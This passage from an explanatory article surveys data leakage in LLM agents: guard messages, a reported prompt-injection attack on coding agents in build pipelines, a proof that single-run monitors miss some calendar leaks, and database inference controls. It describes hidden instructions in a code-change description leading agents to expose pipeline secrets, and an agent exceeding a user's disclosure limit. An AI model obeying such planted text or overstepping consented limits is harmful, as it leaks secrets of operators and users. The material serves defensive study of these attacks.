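Untrained explanations raised the attack success rate by nine percentage points and the share of completed tasks by only 1.5 points. Training removed most of the extra risk, partly because it improved decisions about what to block as well as the messages. But in a separate test with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the guard, Man and colleagues kept the trained decision rules and changed only the messages. The share of completed tasks rose from 60.1 per cent with a fixed message to 86.1 per cent with trained messages, while attacks succeeded about as often (22.1 and 22.6 per cent). A carefully written explanation can therefore help honest users complete more tasks than a fixed message does, without helping attackers. Man and colleagues trained each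 version only once, so repeating the training might give somewhat different figures.

### Approvals that expose secrets together

A host can also leak data when two of its decisions are reasonable separately but not together. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (July 2026) reports on coding agents in build pipelines, the automated steps that test and package software. Elad Meged of Novee Security tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the vendors' own code repositories.

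In the basic attack, a stranger proposes a change to the code and hides instructions in the description. The agent reads the description and asks to run a command. The program around the agent approves the command because it only reads data. The pipeline then posts the command's output on the public discussion page by default. It is sensible to approve commands that change nothing and to show contributors the results, but together these decisions exposed secrets from Anthropic's pipeline.

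Anthropic fixed each flaw that Meged reported, but he found another route each time. The last route needed no connection to an attacker's server and left nothing in the logs. The other vendors' tools also failed at the handoff from one step to the next. When a command ran, Google's tool did not enforce a restriction that the operator had configured. In OpenAI's tool, a later stage could trust files that an earlier stage had written under an attacker's influence.

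Meged recommends checking again at the point where a later step uses the result. A ceiling on which recipients may receive each item would do this. The agent is the only recipient when the pipeline approves the command, but the recipients include the public when the pipeline posts the output, and the trusted rules do not let the public receive the secret. The host must therefore track data through every command, which causes false alarms like those of ChainCaps.

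### A leak that no single run shows

A monitor cannot detect some leaks even if it sees everything an agent does in one run. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, October 2026) describes an assistant that arranges meetings. Its user lets it share when she is free or busy, but not why. In two runs, she has the same free slots. The assistant offers 10 o'clock when she is busy with an ordinary meeting, and 11 o'clock when she is busy with a confidential job interview. Both offers are acceptable, since both slots are free. But the only difference between the runs is the reason she is busy, so the offer depends on something the assistant is not allowed to disclose.

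The requirement covers any two runs *a* and *b* of the same task:

free(*a*) = free(*b*) implies offer(*a*) = offer(*b*).

A single run always satisfies this rule, because comparing it with itself gives the same offer. A monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm therefore can't detect any of these leaks. The proof applies to any such monitor, however capable the model behind it.

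Pandey and colleagues also tested nine models as judges, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on ten versions of this scenario, repeating each version three times. When the judges saw one action at a time, eight blocked none of the 30 cases. Kimi K2.6 blocked three, but it also blocked one of 30 harmless cases, so it probably just blocks more readily. All nine reliably blocked an obviously forbidden email. When they saw both runs together, eight caught the leak in all 30 cases, and Llama 4 Maverick caught it in 17.

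The judges had an advantage over a deployed monitor because the researchers had built pairs of runs that differed only in the hidden reason, whereas a real user has only one calendar. Agents also vary at random, so two different offers may reveal nothing. An auditor needs many runs with different hidden reasons and a statistical test of whether the offers depend on them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no leak in 80 such runs, which is consistent with a leak rate of up to 3.7 per cent. An early analysis wrongly reported a leak because the software was counting a word in the replies, although the assistant had offered the same slots every time.

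Running extra copies of a task takes time and computing power, and blocking every message after the agent has read something private would stop most useful work. The host can instead prevent the leak by giving the model, when it writes the offer, only the times the user is free or busy. But the assistant then can't use the reasons the user is busy to help them, for example by leaving a gap after the interview.

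### What limits, noise and query histories cost

Denning and Schlorer compared ways of preventing attacks such as trackers in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (1983). One is to refuse a question about a group that shares more than a few members with a group already asked about. This stops trackers, which depend on overlapping groups, but it also stops ordinary research. After publishing the total salary of all employees, the system could not publish the total for women, since every woman is in both groups.

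A limit on the number of questions does little against trackers, because two permitted totals were enough to find Dodd's salary. It works better when each answer conveys only a few bits. If an attacker can file only three tickets in the 16-category example, the assistant can convey at most 12 bits, which is too few to identify a four-digit code but enough to narrow 10,000 possibilities to two or three. The limit also prevents a customer with four real problems from filing a ticket for each.

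Adding random noise makes each answer less precise. Suppose the database adds an error with a standard deviation of $5,000 to each total. The difference between two totals then has a standard deviation of about $7,100, so a questioner learns little about a salary of $15,000. But if the database draws new noise for each answer, the questioner can ask for both totals 50 times and average the answers, which reduces the standard deviation of the difference to $1,000.

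The database can prevent users from averaging out the noise by always adding the same noise to the answer to the same question, but it must then detect when two differently worded questions mean the same thing. Denning and Schlorer say that no efficient method does this for arbitrary conditions, and suggest allowing only conditions joined by AND. In an LLM application, users can reword a question endlessly, so the host should derive the noise from the parsed filter, converted to a standard form.

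Noise also means that the rounded or altered entries in a published table may not add up to the stated totals. Noise is suitable for comparisons with other companies, where an approximate figure is useful, but not for the bookkeeper's own invoices.

A system that keeps a history of the questions it has answered can give exact answers until a new answer would reveal too much. Denning and Schlorer describe a system by Chin and Ozsoyoglu that records each total it has released as a row of 1s and 0s, with a 1 for each person the total includes. Before answering a new question, the system checks whether adding and subtracting rows could isolate one person. Subtracting the row for women who are not computer science professors from the row for all women leaves a single 1, for Dodd, so the system would answer one of those questions and refuse the other. The refusal depends on who is in the groups,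 not on what they earn, so it doesn't reveal her salary.

This method has drawbacks. The work for each question grows with the square of the number of people, and the system prevents only the exact disclosure of a single person's value. The order of the questions also determines which ones it answers, so an early, unimportant question can block a later one that somebody needs.

Simpler histories can work when the limit is a running total. In another of Pandey and colleagues' tests, a user agreed to share a limited amount of calendar information. An agent running on Qwen3-30B exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the purpose of the task, the number fell only to 20, because each disclosure looked reasonable by itself. With a guard that added up the disclosures, it fell to zero, and that guard blocked nothing in 120 runs where it had no reason to intervene.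 This was an easy case for a guard because the user's consent came with a definite limit.

A history can only catch combinations of questions that it records. If the host starts a new history for each session, the bookkeeper can ask for the two totals in separate sessions. If it keeps one for each user, she and a colleague can each ask for one total and compare answers. A single history for all of Alder's staff prevents both, but then one employee's question can cause the system to refuse another's.
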